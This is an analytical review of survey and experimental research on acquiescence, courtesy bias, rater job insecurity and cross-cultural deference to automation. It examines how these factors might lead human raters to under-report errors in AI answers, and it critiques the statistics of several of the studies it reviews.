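Smith and colleagues surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries, using two question formats with each person. In the first, people rated 19 statements from "completely disagree" to "completely agree". Nine of the statements were worded in the opposite direction to the rest, so someone with consistent views could not agree with all of them. In the second, people read 21 short descriptions of a person, such as someone who likes to do things in an original way, and rated how similar that person was to themselves. The descriptions covered conflicting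 values, so anyone who claimed to resemble every person described was probably acquiescing.

People who acquiesced when given agree-or-disagree statements were hardly more likely than others to do so when given the descriptions. With the statements, acquiescence was higher among people who saw themselves as similar to others, and in cultures that valued harmony, similarity and openness to influence. With the descriptions, it was higher among people who saw themselves as self-reliant but also connected to others, and in cultures that valued self-reliance and consistency. Extreme responding changed much less between formats, and people who used the end points in one tended to use them in the other.

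The study did not measure power distance. Openness to influence comes closest, but a typical question was about whether people always consult their family before making a decision, which has little to do with obeying a boss. Even so, the results make it unwise to assume that a culture is equally agreeable in every task. Cultures that value harmony acquiesced more on agree-or-disagree statements, but this pattern disappeared when the same people compared themselves with someone else.

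Differences between cultural groups accounted for a substantial share of the variation in each response style, about a quarter. The rest was between people within the same group. The share might differ in representative samples, since Smith and colleagues recruited people through personal networks, community organisations and students' relatives.

Harzing and colleagues (2009) tested two ways of reducing response styles: adding points to the scale and using ranking. They ran two surveys of students in 16 countries. In the first, 1,965 undergraduates rated 18 features of a job on a five-point scale. In the second, a few years later, 1,714 business master's students rated 29 features on a seven-point scale. The last column below shows how much the differences between countries shrank, as measured by the F statistic. For end points, the paper reports 57%, but its F values give 43%.

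| Type of answer | Share on the five-point scale | Share on the seven-point scale | Reduction in differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 21.2% | 13.2% | 69% |
| End points | 28.2% | 23.2% | 43% |
| Positive | 67.9% | 71.5% | 28% |
| Negative | 10.3% | 14.6% | 34% |

A longer scale lets people express a mild opinion without choosing the midpoint, and a strong one without choosing an endpoint. It does much less to reduce the tendency to agree, because someone who wants to be positive can be positive on either scale. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of students differed in age and experience.

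The second survey also asked for rankings. Students read short descriptions of problems at work, each with seven possible solutions, and ranked the best three. The first choice received 3 points, the second 2, the third 1 and the other four none. Every student gives the same set of points, so nobody can approve of everything or give every solution a middling score. Ranking therefore removes all four response styles by definition, but the study could test whether rankings give a truer picture of how countries differ.

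Harzing and colleagues grouped 20 countries by the similarity of their answers and compared the groups with those of the GLOBE project. The United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland were close together when grouped by rankings, as in GLOBE, but scattered when grouped by ratings. On a scale from 0 for the most similar pair of countries to 1 for the least similar, the distance between the United States and Britain was .10 for rankings and .34 for ratings. In the ratings, the United States was much closer to Malaysia, at .04, than to Britain.

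The paper slightly overstates this contrast. It names Malaysia, Turkey and Thailand as the countries closest to the United States in the ratings, but its own figures put Greece, Canada and Ireland closer than Turkey. Some of the difference between the ratings and the rankings may also come from their subjects, since the students rated what they wanted from a job but ranked ways of handling problems at work. Still, there is no obvious reason why Americans would want nearly the same things from a job as Malaysians but not as Britons, so response styles probably explain much of the odd grouping.

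One of the problems that students ranked resembles the situation of a rater who spots an AI's mistake. A superior describes a product wrongly in a meeting with clients, and the student, who knows the technology better, can't point this out without the clients noticing. The solutions include politely correcting the superior, taking the blame, raising the matter afterwards, and doing nothing because any action would make the superior lose face. The answers would directly measure willingness to correct someone of higher rank, but the paper does not give each country's choices.

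### From agreeing with a statement to approving an AI's answer

Agreeing with a survey statement usually has no consequences and can hardly be wrong, whereas a rater who approves an answer claiming that higher interest rates forced inflation up has made a mistake that someone else can check. Acquiescence seems to grow when questions are ambiguous or people are under mental load, so it should distort judgments of vague qualities, such as helpfulness, more than judgments of plain factual errors. Tired raters checking long, technical answers are a likely exception.

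Rating scales are the closest link between the surveys and work on AI. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* found that national samples differed in how often they gave extreme and neutral answers, even when they rated short vignettes. Vignette ratings resemble ratings of AI answers more than self-descriptions do. If a developer investigates only the answers that get one or two stars out of five, it will miss a bad answer that gets three stars from a rater who prefers the middle of the scale, even though a rater who prefers the end points would give the same answer one star.

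Extreme response style could make a developer's monitoring better or worse. If people in hierarchical countries use both ends of the scale more, as Johnson's results suggest, they will give bad answers more one-star ratings, which could make errors easier to find. Harzing's summary, however, links power distance mainly to extreme answers at the positive end, which would raise the ratings of bad answers.

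Answering in a second language has a more predictable effect. Harzing found in 2006 that people gave more middle answers to questionnaires in English than to ones in their native languages, and that those with better English gave fewer middle and more extreme answers. If raters in São Paulo are reluctant to give one star, that reluctance may disappear once the developer translates the instructions into Portuguese.

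Tendencies to agree or give extreme ratings affect comparisons between two AI answers much less, because a rater who is equally generous to both will still prefer the same one. They affect yes-or-no questions more, and the effect depends on the wording. Suppose a rater recognises 60 of 100 planted errors and says yes whenever in doubt. If the question is "Is this answer correct?", the rater approves the other 40. If it is "Does this answer contain an error?", the rater flags all 100, along with any sound answers that raise doubts. A rater who recognises the errors but won't contradict the AI would report too few of them with either wording.

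## Holding back criticism from the person or company that asks

Raters who recognise a wrong answer may still withhold or soften criticism to avoid offending the person or organisation that asked for it. Social scientists call this courtesy bias. It can affect even raters who have no habit of agreeing with statements and feel no awe of the AI. In *Cultural Effects in Usability Assessment*, Yeo (1998) describes an extreme case from Singapore, where someone testing a program broke down and cried while using it, then spoke very positively about it in the interview afterwards.

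Courtesy bias differs from acquiescence in that it depends on who is asking rather than on the statement. If asked to agree that an AI's answer is bad, acquiescent people tend to say yes, while courteous people tend to say no to the company that made the AI but might say yes to a friend. To detect courtesy bias, a researcher therefore has to change who asks the question, not just the wording. Two relevant studies come from usability testing, in which researchers watch people use a program or website and ask them what is wrong with it.

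### An Indian and an American interviewer

In *Culture and International Usability Testing*, Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones asked sixteen Indian graduate students at Virginia Tech to test the website of a student-run charity that supports projects in India. The researchers had deliberately worsened the site by making its navigation bars inconsistent, shuffling its links and giving some pages culturally sensitive colours, such as a black background, which is inauspicious in Indian culture. Each student completed five tasks, such as joining the charity, and then answered a fixed set of interview questions. Eight spoke with an Indian interviewer and the other eight with an Anglo-American.

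The students who spoke with the American named fewer problems, made fewer suggestions and negative comments, made more positive comments and gave the site a higher rating. All these differences were statistically significant, and the clearest was in the number of problems (F(1,7) = 36.75, p < .001).

The statistics are less solid than that figure suggests. The 7 in brackets shows that the analysis treated the sixteen students as eight matched pairs, one student from each group, although they were separate people. A standard comparison of two separate groups would have 14 instead. The F values therefore depend partly on which students happened to share a row in the data. The difference in problems is clear enough that it would probably hold up in a better analysis, but a weaker result, such as F = 5.64 for comments about Indian culture, might not. The results also overlap, because the researchers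 counted every negative comment about the design as a problem too.

Students may have had reasons besides politeness to say less to a foreign interviewer. With the Indian interviewer, they connected the saffron background to the Indian flag, and two praised the picture of Gandhi in the charity's logo. With the American, they called the colours good or the orange unsuitable without mentioning the flag, and nobody brought up Gandhi. They may have assumed that an American wouldn't follow such references. The Indian interviewer also built rapport by mentioning the student's home state and local Indian events. Some students may also have avoided criticising an Indian charity in front of an outsider out of loyalty to their own group rather than courtesy to the interviewer.

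Vatrapu and Pérez-Quiñones suspect that India's high power distance strongly influenced the results, but their experiment can't show this. They measured each student's power distance with a questionnaire scored from 5 to 40, and both groups averaged 19.375. A difference in power distance therefore can't explain why one group criticised more. The interviewer's role can't explain it either, because both interviewers had the same role.

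Power distance might still have made all sixteen students more sensitive to who was asking. To find out, the researchers would have needed a second group of students who were low in power distance. If American students had also said less to a foreign interviewer than to a compatriot, the cause would more likely be foreignness than hierarchy. The researchers raised this possibility but didn't pursue it, because most software goes from America to other countries. They also had only one Indian interviewer and one foreign interviewer, so perhaps the Indian interviewer was easier to talk to.

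### Rank and acquaintance in Malaysia

*Exploring Usability Evaluation of Localised Software in Malaysia* (Yeo, 2002) offers better evidence about rank. Seventeen employees of a Malaysian university tried out a basic spreadsheet program with a Malay interface. Yeo recorded what they said while they worked, gave them a questionnaire and interviewed them. One lower-status employee complained during the test that a single file would take all day, and gave the program 22.5 out of 100 on the questionnaire, the lowest score of all. In the interview, however, the same employee told Yeo that using the program would be more effective.

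Eight of the ten higher-status employees criticised the program in the interview, compared with two of the seven lower-status ones. If status made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Yeo attributes the gap to power distance. Malaysia scores highest on Hofstede's index, and Yeo, as a tutor, outranked the lower-status staff. They may have feared retribution or thought criticism disrespectful.

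A later chapter of the thesis also points to acquaintance. Yeo checked whether the people who struggled most with the program also rated it lowest and criticised it most. They did among participants who already knew Yeo, and among those who had used Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet program. The corresponding results for high-status staff were not statistically significant. Yeo considered the sample too small to analyse status and acquaintance together, but the thesis lists every participant, so a simple count is possible.

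| Employees | Criticised the program in the interview | Gave a positive opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Higher status, knew Yeo | 4 | 2 |
| Higher status, did not know Yeo | 4 | 0 |
| Lower status, knew Yeo | 2 | 1 |
| Lower status, did not know Yeo | 0 | 4 |

In the interviews, two thirds of each rank among those who knew Yeo criticised the program. Among the strangers, everyone of higher status criticised it and everyone of lower status was positive, even though the lower-status strangers had noticed problems while using it. Their negative reactions during the work outnumbered their positive ones by 17 on average, compared with 20 for the higher-status strangers, and none of them gave the program a good score on the questionnaire.

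Some may have doubted their own judgment, since three of the four had never used Lotus 1-2-3. But two of the four higher-status strangers hadn't used it either, and they still criticised the program. Chance alone would produce a split this clean among eight people about 3% of the time, and searching the data for patterns afterwards makes a chance finding more likely. If the pattern is real, rank keeps people from criticising mainly when they don't know how the person asking will react. The study can't show whether Malaysians are more sensitive to rank than people elsewhere, because Yeo tested nobody from a country with low power distance.

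How people are asked seems to matter too, since the same people were franker on paper than in person. Masaaki Kurosu, a Japanese usability expert whom Yeo consulted, believed that interviews put people under the most social pressure and questionnaires under the least. Raters who work alone at a screen escape most of that pressure, but the company they work for may be able to stop paying them.

### How disagreement costs a rater money

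AI companies often rely on other firms to employ or manage their raters. Anthropic engages raters through data platforms that also manage them, according to a company statement in *Decoding Alignment* (2025). The raters who edited and rewrote answers for Google's Gemini worked for Hitachi-owned GlobalLogic or other staffing companies, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). The AI company's instructions reach raters through these firms, and any objections have to go back through the same firms, which want to keep their client happy.

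*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) describes work at the bottom of such chains, drawing on 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews. Most of the interviews were with workers at an outsourcing company in Argentina and on three online platforms in Venezuela, who did tasks such as labelling images and judging search results. One set of instructions told workers that the client valued their individual opinion, but ended by warning that those who gave low-quality answers would get no pay and lose access to the work.

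Software on the platforms flags answers as low-quality. It shows workers the same item twice and penalises them if their answers differ. It also gives them items that already have a label and counts any other answer as a mistake, so a worker who gives the right answer loses accuracy points if the label is wrong. Low scores can lead to a ban, and a banned worker forfeits any earnings below the minimum payout of 5 to 12 dollars. One Venezuelan never found out the reason for a ban, and didn't ask on the platform's chat channel because "if you ask anything, you get banned."

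The Venezuelans earned about 20 dollars a week on average, when the country's minimum wage was, by their account, about one dollar a month. If a banned worker needed ten weeks to find another income, a ban would cost 200 dollars. Even a 1% risk of a ban for objecting to an answer would then cost 2 dollars on average. Some of these tasks pay only a few cents, so keeping quiet is sensible even for someone with no respect for authority.

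These workers did warn one another, in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, about faulty tasks that would mark correct work as wrong. The clients could have used this information, but platform workers generally had no way to send them feedback. Workers at the Argentine company could raise concerns with their team leaders, but they hardly ever reached the client.

The interviews predate ChatGPT, but more recent accounts describe similar pressures. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and concluded that in poorer countries the threat of non-payment leads workers to suppress their own views and guess what the client wants, though they don't estimate how often. They also report that volunteers often label specialised data more accurately than paid workers. They attribute this to motivation, but volunteers may also know more about the subject.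 *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) examined employment contracts that the researchers obtained through European data protection law. It describes surveillance as central to outsourced data work, and says abusive conditions and a lack of influence over policy are among the things that keep workers from fully using their expertise. However, content moderators mostly judge people's posts rather than AI output.

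Raters in the United States, where power distance is fairly low, can also have reason to fear speaking up. In August 2025, more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs. Some heard that their project was winding down, while others blamed complaints about pay and conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*. Gulf News' *Google mass layoff* quotes a former rater who said GlobalLogic paid its own raters 28 to 32 dollars an hour, while those from other contractors got 18 to 22 dollars for the same work. Some workers filed complaints with the US labour board, alleging retaliation for organising. Their objections were to their employer's conduct, whereas correcting Gemini's answers was part of their job. Still, a rater who believes colleagues lost their jobs for complaining may hesitate to tell the same employer that its guidelines are wrong.

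AI companies can choose not to penalise raters for disagreeing. According to Coyne, an Anthropic team reported in 2022 that it had not filtered raters by how far they agreed, and had banned only a few whose work was very poor. The team hoped varied opinions would prove as valuable as a smaller, more carefully filtered dataset. Coyne contrasts this with an OpenAI team that filtered its raters that year.

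### When workers adopt the client's view

Workers who defer may also stop believing they have anything to report. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) spent several weeks at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and conducted 24 interviews there and at other firms. When annotators in Buenos Aires were unsure of a label, they asked a reviewer. The question could then go to a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client, who had the last word. At both companies, workers settled doubts more by asking superiors than by talking to one another. The founder of the Sofia company said of its clients, "we usually obey everything that they say".

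One reviewer in Buenos Aires was entirely sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and then decided she had been "wrong all along". Even an anonymous survey would not recover her original judgment, because she no longer held it. Other workers were uncomfortable judging for themselves. When a prospective client let a team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, the team tried to guess which ones the client would value.

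Such deference is often reasonable, because a client knows what its product is for and can decide whether an SUV counts as a car. But a client's authority doesn't settle factual questions, such as whether higher interest rates forced inflation up. The findings therefore apply best to matters of definition and taste, which in ratings of AI include how blunt, cautious or detailed a good answer should be. Miceli and colleagues also chose companies with clear hierarchies and workers from vulnerable groups, expecting power to be easier to observe there. They did not count how often workers spotted an error and kept quiet.

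### Separating culture from dependence

If raters in a hierarchical country report few errors, they may accept hierarchy or they may need the income too much to risk a dispute. Existing field studies don't separate these explanations. In the fieldwork by Miceli and colleagues, the Buenos Aires workers had steady salaries, while most of those in Sofia were freelancers paid by the picture. Both groups deferred to the client, but this is weak evidence that job security makes little difference, because the salaries were at the legal minimum of 1.70 dollars an hour and left workers well below the poverty line. The Sofia workers were also mostly refugees from the Middle East, so the two groups differed in culture as well as in their contracts.

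*The Data-Production Dispositif* allows a comparison between salaried workers in Argentina and platform workers in Venezuela, but Argentina scores 49 on Hofstede's power distance index and Venezuela 81. If the Venezuelans objected less, either their employment terms or their culture's higher power distance could explain it. The Argentines were also supervised by team leaders, while the Venezuelans were supervised mainly by software.

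Changes within one country would be more informative. According to *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), Venezuelans joined international platforms in large numbers after their country's economic and political collapse in the mid-2010s. *Where does AI come from?* (2025) found them more dependent on platform work than workers in any other Latin American country it sampled. Their dependence grew within a few years, whereas Hofstede thought cultural values changed over centuries. If the same workers had objected less and less as the economy collapsed, dependence would be a more likely cause than cultural values.

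An experiment could better separate the effect of power distance from that of job insecurity. A developer could recruit raters in one country, measure their power distance orientation and randomly assign them to one of two contracts. The secure contract would last six months, and the vendor could not end it because of a rater's judgments. The insecure contract would continue each week only if a reviewer approved. Everything else, including the hourly wage, would be the same. In the hypothetical results below, every group notices 60 planted errors.

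| Raters | Errors reported if only culture matters | If only dependence matters | If dependence silences only those who accept hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept hierarchy, secure contract | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Accept hierarchy, insecure contract | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reject hierarchy, secure contract | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reject hierarchy, insecure contract | 30 | 15 | 30 |

The developer could remove the whole gap in the last column by giving the same raters secure contracts. A researcher who studied only raters on insecure contracts would find a large effect of power distance and might instead advise the developer to recruit elsewhere.

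## Deference to automated systems across countries

Raters who keep quiet to please a client defer to people who can stop paying them. An AI has no such power, so power distance should affect how people treat the AI itself only if they see it as an authority, as they might a manager or a senior expert. Researchers who compare deference to automation across countries have mostly used older systems, such as target finders, route planners and autopilots. These systems' mistakes are easier to define than a chatbot's, so it is clearer when someone should have objected.

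### Trusting a machine and following it

Trust is an attitude, distinct from how people use a system. It is the expectation that the system will help when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. In *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues measured both trust and use, with a program that marks suspected military targets in pictures.

| Measure | What it means | Example with the target finder |
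|---|---|---|
| Stated trust | How much people expect the system to help, according to a questionnaire | Agreeing that such systems improve one's work |
| Compliance | Acting on a signal from the system | Attacking the object it has marked |
| Reliance | Accepting the absence of a signal | Moving on because it has marked nothing |
| Checking | Looking at the evidence before deciding | Opening a sharper picture |
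| Over-reliance | Following the system when it is wrong | Attacking a harmless car that it has marked |

Following a machine can be the better choice. If it is right 80% of the time, people who accept all its suggestions will do better than people who trust their own judgment and are right 70% of the time. To find out whether people defer too much, researchers have to count separately how often people follow correct suggestions and how often they follow incorrect ones.

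Stated trust is a poor substitute for counts of how often people follow or check a machine. People may follow a machine they distrust because they are too busy to check it, or check one they trust because checking takes a single click. Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content, which can raise their trust scores.

### A target finder in three countries

Chien's team recruited 120 university students each in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey for the experiment, published in 2018. Each student supervised five simulated drones. When a drone reached its destination, the student saw a blurry picture and had to decide whether it contained an assigned target. The target finder drew a box around anything suspicious and gave the picture a red border for a likely target, yellow for an uncertain one and green for probably nothing. The student could attack,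 declare the scene safe, or click a button for a sharper picture, which appeared after three seconds. Meanwhile, the student had to steer the other drones away from collisions and danger zones.

The researchers told everyone that the system was fairly but not perfectly reliable. Its red and green signals were right 80% of the time. Its yellow signals were also right 80% of the time for half of the students, but only 20% of the time for the other half. Students learned after each decision whether they had been correct.

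| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede's power distance index | 40 | 58 | 66 |
| Stated trust before the task (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
| Checks per 100 decisions | 48 | 51 | 42 |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 80% | 76% |
| Over-reliance after the system's first failure | .33 | .34 | .45 |

The Turkish students reported the least trust in automation, yet they checked the least. From the questionnaire alone, a reader would have expected them to be the hardest to mislead. Chien and colleagues note that an earlier experiment with a similar button treated a missing check as a sign of trust, and by that measure the Turkish students might have seemed to trust the system most. Chien and colleagues had predicted the opposite result, that Turkish students would be more vigilant than Americans, because they classed Turkey as an "honour culture", in which people guard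 their reputation and are slow to trust.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content, is unlikely to explain the low Turkish trust score. Agreeing with the questionnaire's statements always indicated more trust, so acquiescence would have raised the score. The gap came mostly from questions about whether decision aids provide good and sufficient information, on which Turkish students averaged 3.07 and Americans 4.02. The two groups gave almost the same answers on whether such aids improve performance (3.53 and 3.58). The Turkish students apparently found automation useful but doubted that it gave them enough good information.

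The rate of over-reliance after the first failure is hard to interpret, although it looks like the best evidence for deference. Students in every country were far less accurate than usual on these decisions, with Americans getting 53% right, Taiwanese 55% and Turks 39%. The published figures imply that the target finder was wrong again in around 60% of these cases, although it was designed to be wrong 20% to 40% of the time. They also imply that when it was wrong, Turkish students followed it in about 67% of cases, Taiwanese in 59% and Americans in 52%. This gap is narrower than the original figures suggest and rests on a small, atypical set of decisions.

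### Low skill can look like deference

Across the whole experiment, compliance did not differ significantly between countries. Deferential people should follow more of a machine's suggestions, both right and wrong. People who are simply worse at the task will also follow more wrong suggestions, but will reject more right ones. In the invented example below, a system makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right.

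| Person | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 |
| Deferential | 79 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 94 |
| Unskilled | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |

The Turkish students resembled the unskilled person, attacking more false targets and fewer real ones than the Americans did. Chien and colleagues conclude that the Turkish students were no more compliant than the others, "merely less effective in their use of the automation."

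This doesn't entirely rule out deference, because checking less would itself make people less accurate. But the students may have had other reasons not to check. Those in Turkey used a computer for about 18 hours in a typical week, compared with 25 in the United States and 31 in Taiwan, and the countries rank in the same order on checking. Someone less used to computers may be too busy steering the drones to wait three seconds for a better picture. The American students also came from information science, while the others came from business. The team acknowledges that it can't separate differences between the student groups from differences between national cultures.

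The students' own attitudes are a further reason to doubt that hierarchy explains the Turkish results. In *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede’s Cultural Dimensions, and Big Five*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues report the students' average scores on a power-distance questionnaire, which were 1.56 in Turkey, 1.73 in the United States and 1.96 in Taiwan on a five-point scale. The Turkish students accepted unequal power the least, although Turkey scores highest of the three on Hofstede's index. A researcher who relied on the index would have attributed their behaviour to an acceptance of unequal power that most of their answers did not support.

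Within the Turkish group, students higher in power distance reported slightly more trust in automation. The correlation was .21, so power distance accounted for about 4% of the differences in trust. There was no such relation among the Americans (.00) or the Taiwanese (−.11). The paper tested three cultural values in three countries, and at least one of nine correlations would be this strong by chance about one time in five. None of the team's papers reports whether students who accepted hierarchy checked less or followed more wrong suggestions, which would be a more direct test.

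### The same students and a route planner

While the students searched for targets, most of them also had help in keeping the drones apart. Chien, Lewis and colleagues reported on this part of the experiment in 2020, in *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use*. They divided each country's students into four groups:

- One group had no help.
- One had a program that marked coming collisions on the map but left the steering to the student.
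- One had a planner that offered a detour without showing the route or marking the danger. The student could accept with one click.
- One had both the markings and the planner.

The team predicted that Taiwanese students would accept recommendations they didn't understand because the source was authoritative, and that American and Turkish students would be less willing to. It described Taiwan as a "face culture", where people's standing in a stable hierarchy depends on how others see them. Based on Hofstede's index alone, the team would have expected Turkish students to be the most accepting.

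The prediction held for the unexplained detours. Taiwanese students accepted an average of 11.25, while the American and Turkish groups accepted 5.47. Turkish students accepted only 22% of the detours they were offered. When the map also marked the danger, the average rose to 13.18 in the American and Turkish groups and to 14.67 in the Taiwanese group, and the countries no longer differed significantly. Most of the reluctance among Americans and Turks therefore seems to have come from not knowing why the machine suggested a detour.

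Of the team's results, this one fits the hypothesis best, especially since the Taiwanese students also scored highest on the power distance questionnaire. But accepting the detours was usually sensible. The planner made no errors, and the warnings that triggered it were right 90% of the time. Students who accepted every detour would have prevented all collisions between drones, with only a few unnecessary diversions. The Taiwanese students may have deferred to the machine or noticed that it worked. The researchers could have tested which by using a planner that sometimes chose a dangerous route.

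Chien and colleagues also looked at whether students who trusted the system more accepted more of its unexplained detours. The correlation was .44 in Turkey, .27 in the United States and .17 in Taiwan, where it was not statistically significant. People who obey an authority whether or not they trust it would produce a weak correlation like Taiwan's. But with only about 30 students per country in this group, the difference between Taiwan and Turkey could easily be due to chance.

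The Taiwanese group accepted the most unexplained detours in one task and checked the target finder the most in the other. If their culture had taught them not to question machines, they should have questioned the target finder less as well. But they could click for a better picture of a target, while they had no way to inspect a detour in advance. A rater who accepts an AI's unsupported claim about interest rates might likewise check it if the source were one click away.

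### What airline pilots prefer

The idea that some cultures see a machine as a superior comes partly from aviation. In 1997, Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt published a survey of 5,879 pilots in 12 nations on their attitudes to cockpit automation. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues summarise the team's finding that pilots from cultures high in power distance were more positive about automation and more likely to use it in all circumstances. They suggest that pilots in some cultures may treat the computer as a "high status, electronic crewmember" that nobody should question.

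Their chapter ranks countries by how much pilots accept autocratic command and by how much they prefer and rely on automation. Across the 17 countries in both rankings, the rank correlation is about .76, which is very strong for research on culture. But nearly all of it comes from a gap between two groups of countries. Brazil, Cyprus, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, South Korea and Taiwan take the top seven places in both rankings. The other ten countries are mostly in western Europe or the English-speaking world. The correlation is −.04 among the top seven and .18 among the other ten. Swiss pilots, for example, accepted autocratic command more than most of the ten but liked automation least of all.

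Power distance is therefore only one possible explanation. The ten countries also tended to be richer and more individualist, and their pilots may have had different training or flown different aircraft. A general tendency to agree with survey statements could also contribute, if agreeing raised pilots' scores on both scales.

The survey also covered attitudes rather than particular mistakes. Pilots who like using the autopilot may still watch it closely and take over when it makes a mistake. The team's comparison between an autopilot and a senior colleague is an interpretation, because we can't tell from these rankings how pilots thought of the machine.

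### Nine countries, one aircraft puzzle

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) came closer to measuring deference by letting people change their minds. About 1,000 adults in each of nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training.

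The countries were Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They differ widely enough in power distance to allow a comparison of hierarchical and egalitarian countries, though the paper doesn't make one. Its statistical models adjust for each respondent's country to keep national differences from distorting the other results, but its tables give no results for individual countries.

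With nine countries, only a strong correlation with power distance (at least about .67) would be significant. The samples also differ, since those from Russia and China included only urban adults. Each country's results would have to be split by whether the advice was right, because people who change a wrong answer after good advice are using the AI well.

How often people changed their answers after AI advice varied with their AI background, which the researchers measured with an index of quiz scores, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Someone who knows a little about AI may have enough confidence to use it but not enough experience to recognise its limits. Two countries with the same power distance could therefore differ in how often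 people change their answers simply because their people have had different amounts of practice with AI.

People who got every practice picture right later changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, while those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time. This supports the suspicion that differences in skill explain part of the results from Turkey.

People showed little sign of ranking machines above humans. When the adviser had been extensively tested, they changed their answers more often for a human than for an AI. They preferred the AI only when the adviser was still in training. These results date from 2022, when ChatGPT was at most a few weeks old, so what counted as moderate AI experience then would be low now.

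### Cadets in a strict hierarchy

If life in a hierarchy taught people to defer to machines, military cadets should be easy to mislead. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft puzzle to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

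The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the others. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they changed a right answer to a wrong one 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the others. Those rates include many rounds in which the advice was good. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated rates of about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

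The paper also reports that both groups were equally averse to algorithms, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds. This figure probably doesn't measure aversion well. The number of rounds analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it appears to include rounds in which people had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

The two groups differed in more than hierarchy. The cadets had some instruction in AI, scored higher on the index of AI background (.41 against .25) and identified more of the practice aircraft correctly (77% against 52%). They also took the test in May 2025, about three years after the others. The gap persisted after Kahn and colleagues controlled for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex, but they could not separate the effect of attending West Point from the effects of training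 or the three years between the surveys. Nobody measured the cadets' power distance orientation either, so the cadets may not have accepted hierarchy any more than the others did.

Even so, the result is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which people used to taking orders also accept whatever a machine recommends. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether it was an AI or a human made no significant difference. However, the experiment introduced the AI as a member of the team, so cadets had no reason to treat its advice as an order.

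### Giving a machine a higher rank

*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* describes an experiment that tried to give artificial teammates authority by assigning them a rank. Thirty-one people, each with a rank of two stars, guided aircraft past a danger zone while the teammates suggested routes. The teammates looked either human or robotic and wore one, two or three stars on their uniforms. They all made mistakes at the same rate.

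Participants accepted more advice from human-like teammates of lower rank. Overall, the odds of accepting a suggestion were about 1.6 times as high when it came from a one-star teammate as when it came from a three-star one. The researchers had expected higher rank to increase acceptance, as it might among soldiers. But the evidence is weaker than the number of decisions suggests, because the analysis treated more than 8,000 decisions by only 31 people as independent.

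The stars also probably did not convey authority. Participants rated each teammate on a scale from follower (1) to leader (7), and the average ratings were between 3.75 and 3.95 for every rank. A few participants clearly noticed the stars, including one who trusted a teammate because it "Felt like 3 stars and human attributes to have better judgement". But most seem to have seen a three-star teammate as no more of a leader than the others.

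The paper links the preference for lower-ranking teammates to participants' low power distance orientation, which averaged 2.91 out of 7. This link is speculative because there was no comparison group high in power distance. People who accept hierarchy might have preferred the three-star teammates, or they might have ignored the stars too, since those teammates could not reward or punish anyone.

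## Accepting or correcting a language model's text across cultures

Target finders and route planners give advice that people can accept or reject. A language model also writes finished sentences, which people often pass on as their own. Several recent studies compare how much of this text people in different countries keep. This is slightly different from measuring how often people object, because a writer can change an AI's sentence without telling anyone that the AI was wrong.

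### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans wrote with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words to continue their sentences. They could press Tab to accept a suggestion, press Escape to reject it, or keep typing.

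| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, average per text | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the AI | 53% | 42% |
| Texts in which the writer changed or deleted an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

The Indian writers accepted more suggestions, and more of their final text came from the AI. Both differences were statistically significant, but the tests treated 260 texts by 65 people as if 260 people had written them. If each writer's four texts provided no more information than one would, the difference in the share of AI text would narrowly miss significance (p of about .06).

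Agarwal and colleagues also conclude that the Indians edited suggestions in significantly more texts, but their evidence is poor. They drew 100 random samples from their own data and tested them as if each were a new observation. With this method, almost any difference becomes significant if researchers draw enough samples. An ordinary comparison of the two rates, 63.5% and 59.4%, gives a p-value of about .5.

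People who accept more suggestions also have more chances to change one. If Americans accepted five suggestions per text and later changed each with a probability of 16.5%, they would change at least one in 59% of their texts. Indians who accepted six and changed them at the same rate would do so in 66%. The study therefore can't show whether either group was more willing to correct what it had accepted.

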